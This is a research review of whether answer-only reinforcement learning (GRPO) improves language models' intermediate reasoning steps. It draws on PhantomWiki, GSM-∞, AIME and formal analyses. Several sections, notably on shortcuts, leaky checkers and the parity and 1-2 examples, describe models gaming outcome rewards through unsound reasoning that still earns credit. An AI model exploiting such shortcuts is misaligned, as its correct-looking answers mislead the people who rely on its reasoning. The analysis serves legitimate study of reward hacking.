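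The fictional problems can't have taught the models any useful facts, but training on them might have made the models better at recalling Wikipedia, much of which they had probably read in pretraining. To test this, Kabra and colleagues gave the models new PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ problems that shared no facts with the training problems. Recall can't explain the results, because accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training.

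Better single steps could explain the gains on harder problems. If a model gets each hop right 70% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 24% of four-hop chains and 6% of eight-hop chains. If training raises its reliability to 85% per hop, those figures rise to 52% and 27%, even if it never trained on eight-hop questions. The results on harder problems are therefore indirect evidence that the model carries out individual steps better. They don't show that it writes those steps down correctly, since a model can do part of the work without writing it out.

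### How much of the gain came from formatting or imitation?

A model can score badly because it puts its answer in the wrong place. To see how much this mattered, Kabra and colleagues trained the four small models for 3,000 updates with a reward for using the answer tags and nothing else. In a separate comparison, they used SFT to train the two Qwen3 models on the worked solutions that come with GSM-∞. Both comparisons include F1 scores on HotpotQA:

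| Model | Before training | Format reward only | SFT on GSM-∞ solutions | Answer reward on GSM-∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.357 | 0.38 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.594 | 0.64 | 0.576 | 0.666 |

Much of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's improvement came from better formatting. Training with the format reward alone raised its HotpotQA score from 0.02 to 0.43 and its MuSiQue score from 0.04 to 0.20. Before training, the model mostly failed to present its answers properly, so its large gains are weak evidence of better reasoning.

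The researchers conclude that the Qwen3 and Phi models gained nothing from the format reward, and that all of their improvement on real questions must therefore come from learning to combine facts. The smaller Qwen3 model's HotpotQA scores fit this conclusion, rising from 0.36 to 0.38 with the format reward and to 0.48 with the answer reward. The scores for Qwen3-1.7B fit less well, because it gained about 0.05 from the format reward and 0.07 from the answer reward. Each format score has a standard error of 0.02, so it is unclear from these results whether the answer reward added anything for this model on this test. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the format reward lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score from 0.66 to 0.48, so a reward that ignores the content of the answer can evidently still change how a model performs.

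The SFT comparison bears more directly on the steps, because the GSM-∞ solutions spell out every one. On new GSM-∞ problems, SFT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 2% to 77%, more than the 65% it reached with the answer reward. Qwen3-1.7B did better with the answer reward, reaching 85% compared with 77% after SFT. On HotpotQA, SFT raised the smaller model's score by only 0.04 and lowered the larger model's by 0.02, while the answer reward raised both.

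Kabra and colleagues infer that SFT can overfit to the synthetic task and fail to teach a skill that transfers. This is plausible, but SFT and GRPO differ in more than whether the model sees correct steps. The GSM-∞ solutions have a peculiar style, with sentences such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2". Learning to imitate this may make a model worse at writing reasoning that helps with a question about a novelist. Under GRPO, the model practices on text in its own style. The comparison also uses only one set of real questions, HotpotQA, which is known to allow shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to remove such shortcuts, a model that could handle only single hops scored about 30 F1 points lower on it than on earlier datasets. It would be useful to know how the SFT models did on MuSiQue.

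### More of the intermediate answers appeared

Final answers alone can't show whether the steps improved, so Kabra and colleagues tracked the containment rate, which is how often the reasoning traces contained the correct intermediate answer, for each hop. They measured it on MuSiQue and CofCA while training Qwen3-0.6B on PhantomWiki and on GSM-∞. The rate rose on both test sets with both kinds of training data. The other models showed a similar trend, but the effect was smaller for the larger models on CofCA.

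In the paper, Kabra and colleagues present these results only as curves, and they describe the direction of the change but not its size or which hop improved most. They conclude that answer-only reward improved the groundedness of the reasoning, which they call "a useful byproduct". In their conference slides, they go a little further and say that the models are "learning to take correct intermediate steps".

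The curves for later hops may include final answers, which the training rewarded directly. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers left these out. Based on the mix of question lengths in MuSiQue, a random sample of 500 should contain about 259 two-hop, 157 three-hop and 84 four-hop questions. If final answers were included, they make up more than half of the data for the second hop, about two thirds for the third and all of it for the fourth. The curve for the first hop is the most informative, because the first sub-answer is never the final one and because it has the most data. For a containment rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 questions but more than 5 with 84.

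The sub-questions don't always form a single chain either. As *ConRAG* explains, some MuSiQue questions branch, so the solver has to find two unrelated things, say a king and a city, before asking when the king visited the city. In the sample of training questions that *Compositional Self-Improvement* used, about 15% of the three-hop questions and 46% of the four-hop questions branched. A model can find the second answer in such a question without the first, so a higher containment rate for the second hop doesn't always mean that the model got further along a chain.

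### Did the models remember the answers?

Containment also rose on CofCA, which is the strongest evidence that the models did not simply remember MuSiQue's intermediate answers. On CofCA's altered questions, a model that relied on memory would tend to give the original name instead of the altered one. Wu and colleagues found that several language models did clearly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, which suggests that memory helps models on the usual test sets.

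Kabra and colleagues describe CofCA as a rewritten subset of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Wu and colleagues instead say that the altered part consists of new questions about 300 rewritten Wikipedia passages, and that the questions from those three datasets are an unaltered control group. The CofCA result is evidence against recall from memory only if the containment test used the altered part. It probably did, since that is the part for which Wu and colleagues wrote sub-questions and answers.

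The smaller effect for larger models is harder to interpret. Larger models may already have stated most of the intermediate answers in CofCA before training, which would leave less room for improvement. Alternatively, part of their gain on MuSiQue may have come from better recall, which doesn't help on CofCA. Comparing the starting values on the two test sets would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't discuss those values.

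### Did the models only become more explicit?

Training might have changed what the models write down more than what they work out. Suppose a model correctly identifies the bridge in 60% of questions, both before and after training. If it writes the bridge down in two thirds of those cases before training and in five sixths afterwards, the containment rate still rises from 40% to 50%.

The worked examples in the prompts make this a serious possibility. One PhantomWiki example asks for the friends of a man's child. The solution begins "First I need to find the children of Alvaro Smock", names both children, and then lists the friends of each. Attempts that follow this pattern may reach the right answer more often, and GRPO would then reinforce it. The model could then use the same pattern on questions about real people.

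PhantomWiki might also teach models to list names. Its reward gives partial credit for an incomplete list of right answers. The solution about Alvaro Smock's family names eleven friends, counting one person twice. A model that learned to list people would include the right name more often on MuSiQue, even if it was no better at choosing the right one.

Training on GSM-∞ also raised the containment rate, even though its problems ask for a single number and its worked examples contain no lists of people. A habit of listing names therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the GSM-∞ examples define every quantity on the way to the answer, so they could still teach a model to be more explicit in general.

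If training only made the model write out more of its intermediate answers, that would still be somewhat useful, because people can check those answers only if they are written down. But it would not mean that the model makes fewer mistakes.

Containment rates for the format-only models could help test this, because those models practiced on the same kind of task without any reward for being right, but Kabra and colleagues report only their F1 scores. Even with containment rates, the test would be weak for the Qwen3 models. They already used the answer tags correctly, so nearly all the attempts in a group would receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. These models therefore had little opportunity to pick up a new style of writing. The SFT models would be more informative because they learned to write out every step in a fixed form. If their containment rate rose without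 much improvement in their answers, that would point to a change in style, but the paper doesn't report containment for them either.

### Did the traces become longer, or the conclusions more valid?

The paper doesn't report how trace length changed during training, and longer traces can by themselves raise containment. The 4,096-token limit put some pressure on traces to be short, since an unfinished attempt received no reward, but GRPO would reinforce longer traces if they led to right answers more often. Traces could therefore have become longer or shorter, and the change could differ between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct doesn't write long traces, and its runs took only about a fifth of the computing time of the larger of the small models.

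The paper also doesn't show whether the intermediate steps improved independently of the final answers. F1 scores and containment rates both rose during training, and the containment rates cover all traces, not just those for questions the model answered correctly both before and after training.

A step can also contain the right name and still be wrong. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) point out that a model can take a fact from the supplied text and then draw an invalid conclusion from it. In their analysis, a substantial share of correct answers were reached through "unfaithful" steps, meaning steps that the text or the rules don't support, and some traces with no such steps still ended in a wrong answer. A search for names would miss many of these errors. Kabra and colleagues don't report having people or models grade the traces, so it is unclear how often a trace that contained the right name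 also used it correctly.

One of the worked examples, a knights and knaves solution that the researchers wrote by hand, contains a contradiction. It concludes that James must not be a devil, "so James is a devil", then continues "Wait, let me reconsider" and reaches a consistent answer. A search for the right conclusion would find it but miss the contradiction, which a check of every step would find. The prompts for PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ didn't include this example, so it didn't affect the containment results.

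### What was missing from the comparison

None of the models was rewarded for individual steps. The study compares each model with its own earlier checkpoints, so it shows that containment rose under an answer-only reward, but not whether rewarding each step would have raised it more. The closest the study comes to step-by-step training is SFT on full solutions, which gives the model no feedback on its own steps.

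A process reward would have been feasible. Kabra and colleagues say that rule-generated datasets rarely come with full solutions, but GSM-∞ does, and a program could compare a model's intermediate quantities with those in the solution. PhantomWiki could also supply intermediate answers, because the Prolog query for the birdwatching question contains variables for the birdwatcher and the friend, and Prolog can return those names along with the nephew's. Researchers could use either dataset to train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one for the answer and the other for the steps, and then compare their traces on MuSiQue.

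### Larger models and real training questions

Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well on the real questions before any training, and synthetic training helped them less consistently. Kabra and colleagues suggest that poorer training settings may be part of the reason. A shortage of GPU memory made them cut the number of attempts per question from 16 to 8 for the 4-billion-parameter models and to 4 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

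Small groups are a particular problem for strong models. If a model solves a question 90% of the time, all attempts succeed in about 19% of groups of 16, 43% of groups of 8, and 66% of groups of 4. GRPO gets no training signal from these groups, so the 7-billion-parameter model may have learned nothing from many of its easier questions.

But the settings can't be the whole explanation. Phi-4-mini-reasoning is about the same size as Qwen3-4B and also had 8 attempts per question, yet the researchers include it among the models that improved consistently. Qwen3-4B may have had less to learn from these tasks. The larger models also had only one run per dataset, which makes it harder to tell a real difference from chance. The rise in containment may not extend to much stronger models.

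Fictional questions helped, but models gained more from training on 10,000 real questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue, with F1 as the reward. The gains were largest on the dataset that the training questions came from. There are no containment rates for the models trained on real questions, so it is unclear whether fictional questions are especially good for the intermediate answers or whether any multi-hop training with an answer reward would have the same effect.

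*S³-R1* (2026) also combines reinforcement learning with synthetic multi-hop questions and tests the result on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and CofCA. It does not replicate the original experiment, because it adds hard synthetic examples to the other training data and its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has to retrieve documents before answering. Independently repeating the original experiment would be particularly useful because six of that experiment's nine authors also helped create PhantomWiki. The code is public, and a single run takes about 100 GPU-hours or less for the small models, so other groups could repeat the training and score the traces with stricter measures.

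## Why would a reward that sees only the answer change the steps?

Over many attempts, an outcome reward can separate good steps from bad ones, provided that good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does. This could explain Kabra and colleagues' result, even though GRPO can reinforce a flawed trace as strongly as a flawless one. On the birdwatching question, the flawed attempt B reached the right answer by luck and got +1, the same as the flawless attempt A. But the other two flawed attempts, C and D, ended in wrong answers and got −1 each, so the three flawed attempts averaged −0.33.

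### The gap between sound and unsound traces

Wen and colleagues turn this idea into a short theorem. Call a trace sound if its reasoning is accurate and complete. For a given question, let

- p be the chance that the model writes a sound trace,
- α be the chance of a right answer after a sound trace, and
- β be the chance of a right answer after an unsound trace.

With a reward of 1 or 0, sound traces earn α on average and unsound traces earn β. The average over all traces is

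μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group of attempts, the mean reward is close to μ and the standard deviation is close to σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). GRPO's formula then gives these expected advantages:

sound trace: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound trace: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

Both signs depend only on the gap α − β. If α is larger than β, training on average makes sound traces more likely and unsound ones less likely, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Wen and colleagues call this condition logical coherence. They expect it to hold in most cases because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a model a strong tendency to reason logically.

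The table shows the result for a model that writes a sound trace 30% of the time.

| α | β | Average reward μ | σ | Expected advantage, sound | Expected advantage, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.49 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 | +0.58 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

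With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the advantage of a sound trace is 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.49, or about +1.00. Raising β to 0.5, as might happen with yes/no questions, lowers the advantage to +0.58. In 100 attempts, 27 right answers would then come from sound traces and 35 from unsound ones, so most of the rewarded traces would be unsound. Training would still favor sound reasoning, because 90% of sound traces reach the right answer and only 50% of unsound ones do.

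The signs flip once β exceeds α. This can happen because a sound trace can lose its reward by running out of tokens or by giving the answer in a form the checker rejects, while some shortcuts hardly ever fail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, for example when a bias from pretraining happens to produce the right answer and training reinforces it. They suggest human feedback may be needed in such cases. They also point out that the theorem covers only the questions used in training, so it can't by itself explain why practice on fictional families helped with real questions.

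The algebra would work for any other property of a trace. Wen and colleagues themselves substitute "long" for "sound" and find that GRPO makes traces longer if long traces reach the right answer more often than short ones. GRPO would also favor traces that name many people or define every quantity if those traces were right more often. The theorem is therefore compatible with both explanations of Kabra and colleagues' containment rates, that the models reasoned better and that they only became more explicit.

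### When the gap changes during training

Checking the answer is an imperfect test of sound reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, classes a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how GRPO behaves with an imperfect checker. Its central quantity is J, the share of good attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of bad attempts that it accepts. If "good" means sound, J is α − β.

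In Rad and colleagues' model, training eliminates bad attempts if J is positive, leaves their share unchanged if J is zero, and makes them dominant if J is negative. A small positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The errors they introduced were in judging whether a program was correct, so applying the result to unsound reasoning traces with right answers is an inference.

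There is a reason to be careful with that inference. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes random errors, which a model can't learn to trigger, from systematic errors, which it can. A shortcut is systematic. Take a model with p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, as in the second row of the table, and suppose that its unsound traces are of two kinds. Out of every 100 attempts, 10 use a shortcut that works 95% of the time, and 60 contain muddled reasoning that works 7.5% of the time. Together these give the average of 0.2. The expected advantages are then:

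- sound traces: +1.00
- shortcut: +1.10
- muddled reasoning: −0.68

Although the theorem's condition holds, each use of the shortcut gets slightly more reinforcement than each sound trace. At first, training mainly removes the muddled reasoning, which is an improvement. But as that disappears, shortcuts make up a growing share of the remaining unsound traces, and β rises in this example, although Wen and colleagues expect it to fall during training. Once shortcuts make up about 94% of the unsound traces, β passes α and training starts to favor unsound traces.

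*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers some evidence from coding, where the reward errors came from gaps in real test suites and not from artificial noise. J was positive, and wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any of the three model families. However, they showed signs of disappearing in only one family, while their share stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The study may have been too small to detect a slow decline, but we would also expect these programs to persist if some reward errors are systematic, and nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

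### How one step gets credit

Wen and colleagues' theorem treats a trace as either sound or unsound, so it doesn't explain what happens to a correct step, such as the correct statement about Tom in attempt C, when the trace later goes wrong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a more detailed account.

They model a trace as a series of S choices. At each step, the model picks one operation from a fixed list, such as "look up the sibling" or "look up the spouse", and the operation determines what the model writes next. Training changes how often the model picks each operation, but not what the operations do. Barzilai and colleagues call the operations tasks, so their main quantity is the task-advantage ratio. For operation j at step s, it is

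ρ = P(right answer | the model picks j at step s) / P(right answer | it picks something else at step s)

Their version of training is simpler than GRPO. It samples attempts until one succeeds and then makes the choices in that successful trace more likely. In a single update, the expected change in the operation's score, which determines how likely the model is to pick it, is proportional to

P(picks j | right answer) − P(picks j) = P(picks j | right answer) × (1 − P(picks j)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

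The left side compares how common the operation is among successful traces with how common it is among all traces. The sign of the right side depends only on ρ, so training reinforces a step exactly when choosing it raises the chance of a right answer (ρ > 1).

Suppose the model picks "look up the sibling" for Maria in 40% of its attempts. Of those attempts, 90% end in the right answer, compared with 30% of the others, so ρ is 3. In 100 attempts, 36 succeed with the look-up and 18 without it. Two thirds of the successful traces use the look-up, compared with 40% of all traces, so learning from successes makes the look-up more common. GRPO has the same effect, since Wen and colleagues' algebra applies to "traces that look up the sibling" as well as to "sound traces". GRPO penalizes the correct look-up in attempt C, but reinforces it in the many attempts that succeed.

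Barzilai and colleagues then ask how long it takes to learn a whole chain. They assume that the right operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + m, that every wrong operation has a ratio below 1, and that both remain true as the model improves. Let p₀ be the starting model's lowest chance of picking the right operation at any step, and let k be the smaller of p₀ and the error rate that one is willing to accept. With high probability, training then reaches that error rate after a number of updates proportional to

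(1 + 1/m) × S² × log(S/k) / k²

The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, so a trace twice as long needs about four times as many. The proof shows that the model becomes nearly certain to choose the right operation at every step, so its steps improve along with its answers.

The number of updates understates the computation required, though, because the batch size in the proof also grows with S² and counts only successful attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each training example requires about a thousand attempts.

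### Three kinds of problem

Everything now depends on the margin m, and Barzilai and colleagues work through three cases in which it behaves very differently.

**Every correct step helps.** Each wrong operation multiplies the chance of success by some factor λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, a trace with one wrong operation succeeds half the time and a trace with three succeeds 12.5% of the time. At every step, a correct operation makes success 1/λ times as likely as a wrong one, or twice as likely here. This ratio stays the same however long the trace is, so training is fast. Barzilai and colleagues think that most reasoning problems given to language models are like this, because a model can often recover from a mistake but does better without one. They argue for this but don't measure it. It seems reasonable for questions about fictional families, where following the wrong person usually leads to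 the wrong name.

In parity, the standard example, a chain of steps does better than guessing only if every step is correct. The input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the string and decides whether to multiply in each number. The answer is always right if all d decisions are right, but right only half the time if even one is wrong.

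A correct decision therefore helps only if the other d − 1 are also correct. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the chance of that is 1/2^(d−1), so

P(right answer | correct decision) = ½ × (1 + 1/2^(d−1))

P(right answer | wrong decision) = ½

The ratio is 1 + 1/2^(d−1), which makes the margin 1/2^(d−1). With five numbers, a correct decision raises the success rate from 50% to 53%. With 20 numbers, the margin is about one in 524,000, and the formula above gives roughly 260,000 times as many updates as for a problem of the same length with a margin of 1. The reward still favors correct decisions, but far too weakly to be useful. Feedback on steps makes a large difference here. Earlier work that Barzilai and colleagues cite shows that models can efficiently learn sparse parities, in which the hidden subset is small, if training supervises the intermediate steps.

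**The outcome depends on the starting model.** In the last case, training settles on a wrong procedure. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model then writes two more numbers, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts three sequences, including the prompt: 1‑1‑1, 2‑1‑1 and 1‑2‑2. Writing 1 twice always succeeds, while writing 2 twice succeeds only if the prompt was 1, which is half the time. Mixed pairs always fail.

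Let q be the model's chance of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1, it succeeds when its other number is also 1, which has probability q. If it writes 2, it succeeds when its other number is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − q)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore

ρ = 2q / (1 − q)

This is above 1 only if q is above 1/3. A model that starts at q = 0.4 learns to write 1 every time and reaches a success rate of 100%. A model that starts at q = 0.3 succeeds 30% of the time after writing 1 and 35% of the time after writing 2, so training pushes it toward 2. It ends up always writing 2 and stays at a success rate of 50%.

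This second model's accuracy rises throughout training, from 0.3² + 0.7²/2, or 33.5%, to 50%, while its rate of correct steps falls from 30% to zero. Someone who watched only the reward would think training was going well. A process reward for writing 1 would have worked from either starting point, because its value doesn't depend on what the model does at the other step.

The example is unrealistic in an important way because the model's choices can't depend on the prompt. A real language model could learn to write 2 after a prompt of 1 and something else after a prompt of 2. The general account is also simplified. It assumes that the model already has every operation it needs and that its chance of picking one depends only on its position in the trace. But how good the starting model is probably matters in real training too, because a correct step tends to earn reward only if the model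 is likely to complete the rest of the solution correctly, and a weak model often isn't. Rad and colleagues' analysis includes a more extreme case, in which the model never produces a good attempt, so training has nothing to reinforce.

### Are step rewards statistically necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

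Their method recovers the step rewards from the totals. Given many traces, each with one overall score, it finds a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the scores as closely as possible. An ordinary algorithm for step rewards can then use these estimates. If H is the number of steps and N the number of traces, the error in estimating how good a policy is (a policy being a way of choosing steps) is at most proportional to

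H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C measures how well the data cover the steps that matter. For a fixed error, the data required grow with H³, which is substantial but much slower than the exponential growth many researchers had expected.

The result rests on five assumptions:

- The traces come from a fixed dataset, not from the model as it learns.
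- The data include every step, in every situation, that the policies under consideration might take. C is the largest factor by which such a policy visits a step more often than the data do.
- The overall score is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- What happens next depends only on the current state, and different routes can lead to the same state.

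The last of these is a problem for language models. A chess position is the same whichever moves led to it, so data from one game can help in another. For a model that writes text token by token, the state is everything written so far, so two traces that diverge never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that covering the steps then means covering entire traces, which can require exponentially more data. Treating an intermediate answer as the state, however it is worded, might make traces behave more like chess, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

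The assumption about sums matters even more for the question of correct steps. In the birdwatching example, attempts B and C each have three correct steps out of four, but B earns an outcome reward of 1 and C earns 0, so the outcome reward can't be a sum of those step scores. The theorem would apply to a grader who reported "three out of four steps correct" without saying which three, but it doesn't show that checking the final answer gives the same information. The theorem guarantees a policy with a high total reward, and a model that uses a shortcut meets that guarantee if the shortcut earns the maximum.

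Jia and colleagues also show how to derive feedback for each step from the final reward. A step's score is how much it changes the expected final reward, which one can estimate by continuing from that point many times. They prove that maximizing these scores leads to the same best policy as maximizing the final reward. But the scores measure whether a step is useful for getting the answer, not whether it is sound.

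GRPO trains a model on its own new attempts, so the assumption of a fixed dataset doesn't fit it either. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to that setting. It finds a similar near-equivalence between outcome and step rewards when a limited range of experience can cover whatever the policies might do. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the problem's dimension under step rewards, and exponentially under outcome rewards. So even when the goal is only a high total reward, outcome rewards are far less efficient than step rewards in some problems.

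### Which synthetic tasks should widen the gap?

The theory suggests some features to look for in a training task. Most of what follows is inference, because the studies of synthetic training don't measure α and β.

The number of possible answers should matter. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of a right answer after flawed reasoning as a mixture of guessing and systematic preference:

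β = w/n + (1 − w)s

Here n is the number of options, w is the weight on random guessing, and s is the chance that something other than its reasoning leads the model to prefer the right option. With pure guessing, β is 0.5 for a yes/no question and 0.04 for a question with 25 possible answers, the number of people in each of Kabra and colleagues' PhantomWiki worlds. But if w is 0.5 and s is 0.6, β falls only from 0.55 to 0.32 between the same two questions, because adding options doesn't remove systematic shortcuts. For instance, if a question asks for a nephew, a model can rule out every woman in the articles without following the chain.

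*Gazal-R1* (2025) illustrates the risk with a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions. Its developers observed that complex medical problems in this format often have simple, guessable answers, and concluded that the model could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical reasoning. They did not compare it with a model trained on open-ended questions, so the format may not be the only cause.

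Fictional facts should also lower β. On a real question, a model may remember the answer but write a poor trace, which the reward then reinforces. The effect of memory on training is hard to isolate. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute about Qwen models that improved at mathematics after training with random rewards. Some researchers think the training reinforced memorized solutions, since the models had apparently seen the test problems before. Others attribute the gains to the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards don't reliably help. For multi-hop questions, a natural test would be to train models on real and fictional versions of the same questions and compare their steps.

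Rule-generated problems may also raise α, because their answers usually have one accepted form, so the checker should rarely reject the answer a sound trace reaches.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the value of graded difficulty. It studies a problem that resembles a multi-hop question with the language removed. The input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and the model has to name the end of the chain that contains that point. The model can write down any number of intermediate points, and the reward depends only on which end it names.

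The reward doesn't require an efficient method. A model that mostly steps backward and only occasionally forward will eventually reach the right end and earn the full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless prove that a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the links one at a time, provided that it begins with a slight preference for going forward and that enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. The model can then follow longer chains too. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

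The reason is similar to that for parity. An untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Nearly every attempt on a long chain includes a jump, so a correct step elsewhere hardly affects the outcome, whereas on a short chain one correct step may be enough.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, with rewards for the final answer and its format, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

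| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model trained only on problems up to difficulty 10 did far better than one trained only on the hardest problems. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version of the task with a single chain of variables, a language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then computed forward, as expected. This check covered only correct solutions after training, so it doesn't show how much the training changed the steps.

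Training on questions of graded difficulty may also help a model resist shortcuts. The shortcut in Trivedi and colleagues' calculation works 70% of the time. For a model that gets each hop right 90% of the time, that beats following the chain on four-hop questions but not on two-hop questions, where following the chain succeeds up to 81% of the time. Practice on short questions could therefore reinforce the habit of following the chain. If it also raised the model's accuracy to 95% per hop, following the chain would succeed on about 81% of four-hop questions, beating the shortcut there too. Kabra and colleagues' training data mixed easy and hard problems, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

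Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in real language models. For PhantomWiki, researchers should be able to estimate it roughly before any training by sampling the model's attempts, using the Prolog query to find the correct friend, and comparing the success rates of attempts that do and don't identify her. If the rates differ widely, an outcome reward should make the model identify the correct friend more often. If they are close, the model has another way of reaching the answer, so its answers may improve without its steps becoming more correct.

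## Does answer-only reward improve the steps in mathematics and in mazes?

In competition mathematics, answer-only training made a large model reach right answers through sound reasoning more often. In mazes, where a program can check every step, it made a small model find far more correct paths, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The results differ partly because researchers graded the traces differently, but the tasks also differ in how often a faulty trace still earns the reward.

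### Competition mathematics

Wen and colleagues designed their experiments to answer a challenge from Yue and colleagues (2025), who had tested many models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models already had all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training made these easier to find but reduced their variety. Wen and colleagues object that the comparison counts every right answer, including those reached by bad reasoning.

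The objection is reasonable for the AIME, the US school competition that supplies their main tests. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after answer-only training on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each reasoning trace three times. The original model caught up on Pass@K as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if the reasoning is also sound, at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

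The lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. The model may have seen the answers to older problems. On a 2024 problem about a tetrahedron, it used a wrong volume formula, filled a matrix with wrong entries, skipped the calculation and still gave the right answer, 104. It may have memorized the answer or, given the number of attempts, reached it by luck.

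On three other test sets the trained model had little or no advantage. The original model could already solve most of Math-500 and AMC23 within a few attempts, either because the problems were simple or because they had appeared in its pretraining data. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the original. Many Minerva problems come from physics and have free-form answers, whereas DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

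The AIME result doesn't quite refute Yue and colleagues. A sound line of reasoning that the original model produces once in 5,000 attempts would usually be missing from a sample of 1,024, so training may still have made rare reasoning common without creating any new reasoning. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points and a few problems can make a visible gap.

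### What happened during training

To find out when the improvement begins, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. Their version got about 44% of answers right on a single attempt, below the 50% or more that DAPO's developers had reported. They sorted the 17,000 training questions into easy ones, which the original model solved at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones, which it never solved.

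In both groups, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the earliest training steps and kept rising. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 also improved within 20 training steps, each with 16 updates to the model. The rising share is better evidence of improved reasoning steps than the comparison at large K, because getting more answers right doesn't by itself raise that share.

The reasoning improved slowly, however. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those answers still came from flawed reasoning. On the hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the soundness of the reasoning. The flaws on easy questions may persist because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question once every attempt at it is correct, so any further improvement has to come from training on other questions.

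### How much the judge could distort the result

The judge can accept bad reasoning or reject good reasoning, and these errors affect the comparison differently. Suppose the original model answers a problem correctly 50 times in 1,024 attempts, always through bad reasoning, and that requiring three favorable verdicts still lets through 0.8% of bad traces. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is then 33%. Such errors give the original model undeserved credit, so at large K they would tend to hide the trained model's lead.

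Wrong rejections are more worrying. Wen and colleagues instruct their judge to look for missing steps, and the solutions they print from the original model are short, so a strict judge might reject some that a teacher would accept. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in several other judges, including a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. On a test set of solutions with right answers, these judges caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged many sound ones over trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Wen and colleagues don't report how often their judge wrongly rejected traces from each model.

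### Other measurements in mathematics

Ding and colleagues also followed a training run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the DAPO problems with an answer-only reward. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The starting level is plausible, since *Beyond Correctness* (2025), using Claude as the judge, found a share of 26% for the same model before training.

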